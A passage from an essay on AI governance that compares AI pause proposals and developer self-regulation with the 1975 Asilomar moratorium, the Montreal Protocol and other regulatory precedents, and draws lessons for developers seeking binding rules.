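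Berg, however, was talking about scientists who regulate themselves. Governments have often regulated commercial industries, and Congress could bind every leading American developer with one statute, but so far it has lacked the will. In September, ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described inaction in Washington while the industry was warning of harm. The November elections may have changed this. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice.

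### Rivals abroad

Chips are easier to control at a border than AI models because customs officers can count chips. The United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and in November members of Congress pushed for stricter controls. Some chips may be getting past the existing controls. Lau and colleagues report allegations that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, helped supply restricted chips to China.

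Members of the Montreal Protocol put pressure on countries that stayed out by refusing to buy their CFCs and refrigerators. This works only on a country that needs to export. The country in the earlier example sold half of its 200 refrigerators abroad. If it sold only 40 abroad, it could lose all those sales and still earn $4,800 outside the treaty, compared with $4,000 inside. With the trade restrictions in place, it would earn more by joining only if it exported more than a third of its refrigerators. A country that wants advanced AI mainly for its own army, factories and laboratories would likewise lose little if other countries stopped buying its AI services, so the threat of a ban would put little pressure on it.

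The treaty also paid poorer countries to comply. Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, similarly suggest combining limits on access to dangerous capabilities with efforts to reduce countries' reasons for wanting them. But removing a government's fear of falling behind a military rival is much harder than paying for a different refrigerant.

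In 2023, FLI responded to the worry about foreign competition by arguing that a six-month pause was too short for anyone to catch up. That may have been right, but the argument gets weaker the longer a pause lasts.

### Who pays, and what the rule can say

CFC limits imposed costs that depended mostly on where a company operated and what it sold, whereas the costs of limiting the pace of AI depend heavily on how advanced a company is relative to its competitors. A 2023 open letter proposed a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. This would have held up OpenAI first, while developers with weaker models could have kept training until they caught up. Elon Musk signed the letter and then started his own AI company, as Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* points out. A pause would have given him time, though this doesn't show why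 he signed.

The waiting period Amodei proposed could preserve the leading developer's advantage. Developers gain and lose the lead within a year or two, so their views on a particular rule may change just as fast.

At a panel in December, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, argued that inconsistent state rules cost smaller businesses the most, and gave the example of conflicting requirements to verify users' ages (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The argument is good for such laws but much weaker for laws on advanced AI, which mostly exempt small companies.

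A rule on advanced AI can refer to the amount of computation used in training, which a developer can calculate before training starts. FLI considered this a good proxy for how powerful a model is. But two models trained with equal computation may have very different abilities and safeguards, whereas a ton of a particular CFC does the same damage whoever makes it. The biologists had a similar problem and sorted their experiments by likely danger. AI models could be sorted similarly by testing them for dangerous abilities, but a developer can run those tests only after training the model.

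The harm threshold in Anthropic's October draft bill sounds exact, but a judge would have to predict the damage and injuries before they occurred.

### Asilomar as a model for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar, where participants drew up 23 principles. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) has since collected more than 5,700 signatures, but signing did not oblige anyone to stop doing anything. One principle is that developers should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another is that AI systems designed to improve themselves rapidly must be subject to "strict safety and control measures". By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was warning that AI had begun to help build its successors, which is close to the situation this principle describes. But the principle does not specify the measures, so even a willing developer could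 not have followed it.

FLI's open letter of March 2023 was closer to the biologists' letter of 1974. It asked for a pause of at least six months on a specific activity, training systems more powerful than GPT-4. When asked for a precedent, FLI cited Asilomar. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. A year later, Aguirre wrote that the AI companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

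FLI believed that the developers would have liked to pause but felt pressure from competitors, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. This would be an assurance problem, and FLI's letter was a poor way to solve one. If only a very small pool of developers could train such models, nearly all of the letter's 30,000 signers had nothing of their own to pause. In 1974, the scientists best placed to break the moratorium had signed the letter calling for it. The biologists also had a conference planned for early 1975, whereas FLI conceded that the coordination it wanted would take longer than six months.

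Max Tegmark, FLI's president, still counts the pause letter as a success because it made people take the dangers of AI seriously, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) gives this some support, reporting six months after the letter that the debate had deepened public unease. In 2025 FLI asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. More than 106,000 people have signed. Because this ban has no fixed end, FLI can't answer the worry about foreign competitors by saying that the delay is short.

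Anthropic revived the idea of a pause in June 2026. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) replied that three years of progress had passed since the letter calling for one, humans were still around, and unemployment was only 4.3 percent. That is a fair answer to anyone who predicted disaster by 2026, but a weak one to people who wanted time to prepare for a danger they could not measure, and it came a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

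The comparison with Asilomar has become closer in some ways since 2015, when Grace found that Asilomar differed from work on AI safety most in timing. The biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do, while people worried about AI were preparing for dangers at least 15 years away. She also noted that AI researchers rarely led the efforts on AI risk, whereas famous molecular biologists had led the pause. By 2026 AI developers were investigating real break-ins, and many of their employees wanted the government to prepare for a slowdown.

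About 300 people met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the conference's fiftieth anniversary. They discussed several subjects, including AI in biotechnology, and published 27 "entreaties", each of which needed support from only a tenth of attendees. *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (Making Science Public, 2026) distinguishes these from the promise scientists made in 1975 about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into rules. The entreaties are requests for other people to act, so they contain no promise that a regulator could adopt.

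The distinction between a promise and a request is also useful for AI. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses its own new models for most research is a promise that Congress could copy into a statute, while the employees' statement was a request. Requests can also work, as when NIH wrote the guidelines requested in the 1974 letter.

### Who sets the agenda

Blue and Hogan think AI developers should not copy Asilomar at all, and they extend Benjamin Hurlbut's criticism of expert control to AI. Well-known critics of the industry, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent from the 2017 conference, and Blue and Hogan think its principles drew attention to human extinction and away from harms AI was already causing, such as surveillance and discrimination. They also object to the phrase "give society a chance to adapt" in the 2023 letter, because it implies that developers will decide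 what to build and the public will adjust.

In *Taking responsibility* (2025), Hurlbut adds that this kind of self-government may keep the public quiet for a while but has ended up producing distrust. Shobita Parthasarathy, a scholar of science policy, suggests that the 1975 Asilomar conference may have made it harder for scientists to consider the concerns of people around the world (Ford School of Public Policy, *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, 2025).

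Berg and Baltimore conceded to Grace that the Asilomar format suits scientific questions and would not work for a dispute like the one over stem cells, which was mainly about values. By that reasoning, a meeting of experts could reasonably recommend how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but it would have no special authority on who should control AI or what it should be for. Berg also thought that the presence of journalists kept Asilomar from looking like a secret meeting.

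Asilomar's defenders have a better argument than its critics. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* credits the conference with establishing norms for risky research and a way to reconsider them, so that scientists could loosen the rules when their fears proved exaggerated. *Scientific slop*, an article on AI-generated research, argues that competition led scientists to drop most of the restrictions within a decade, and that Asilomar "succeeded rhetorically while failing substantively". Competition did make biologists impatient, but NIH relaxed its rules after specialists in infection had reviewed the danger, and the mouse experiments then supported its decision.

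The critics' best reply is that the public could have taken part without doing damage. Michael John Gorman, director of the MIT Museum, recommends the citizens' board that reviewed recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, as a model for AI, according to MIT News. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, finds that local rules around Boston helped the biotechnology industry operate there and did not hinder research. But the Cambridge board faced the fairly narrow question of whether laboratories in one city could work safely under rules NIH had already written. A city has no control over a model a company trains elsewhere, so a citizens' board for AI would probably have to be national.

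### Lessons for developers, with exceptions

Six cases can prove very little. The seven features in the table, if each is either present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and six cases can cover at most six of them. Even five successes out of five would be weak evidence, because a method that works only 55 percent of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding five times in a row. That calculation also assumes the cases were picked at random, but historians mostly write about requests that led to something, and a study that started from failed requests might reach different conclusions. Grace calls Asilomar a single data point, valuable mainly because there are so few others.

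A developer that wants a binding rule, and not only credit for supporting one, should name the rule. In 1974, biologists asked their colleagues to stop two specific classes of experiment. DuPont is an exception, because its 1986 request for limits on CFCs gave no level or date, yet governments agreed on a treaty within a year. The EPA and environmental groups already had detailed proposals by then, so DuPont mainly had to stop objecting. Members of Congress have several competing AI bills, so a developer that declines to choose among them leaves more unsettled than DuPont did.

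A developer that needs its rivals to hold back before any law exists should probably sacrifice something first, as Berg did when he gave up his own experiment. This matters less if Congress is ready to act. The refrigerant makers who supported the 2020 law on HFCs sacrificed very little and received valuable permits for free, yet the law passed and cut emissions. Congress needed their political support and could accept it without believing their motives were pure.

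When a law leaves important terms for a regulator to define, its supporters should expect to argue over them for years. Chemical makers are still disputing what counts as an "unreasonable risk" ten years after they backed the stronger version of TSCA. After 1926, the aviation industry's leading association instead praised its new regulator, which was also providing beacons and landing fields at public expense. An AI regulator would have much less to offer the companies it supervised.

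A rule should cover people outside the group that asked for it if the danger is the same whoever causes it. The biologists' rules, the NIH Guidelines, did not bind companies, which led directly to the fight in Congress. Berg and Baltimore said that companies followed them anyway, but those companies had to satisfy their neighbors and the FDA. An AI developer that stays out of a voluntary agreement can usually release its model without anyone's approval.

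When nobody can yet measure a risk, the first rule will probably be too strict or too lenient, so a developer should support a process for changing it. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol repeatedly, and NIH relaxed its Guidelines within three years. The main reason to doubt that such a process will work is the airline law of 1938. It let the Civil Aeronautics Board allow more competition, but for decades the Board let no new airline compete with the established ones on equal terms. The power to change a rule is of little use if the companies that benefit from it have the most influence over the regulator.

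State governments could be another source of correction, unless federal law prevents them. At the December panel, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for three years, which, according to Keith, he called "a lifetime in AI."
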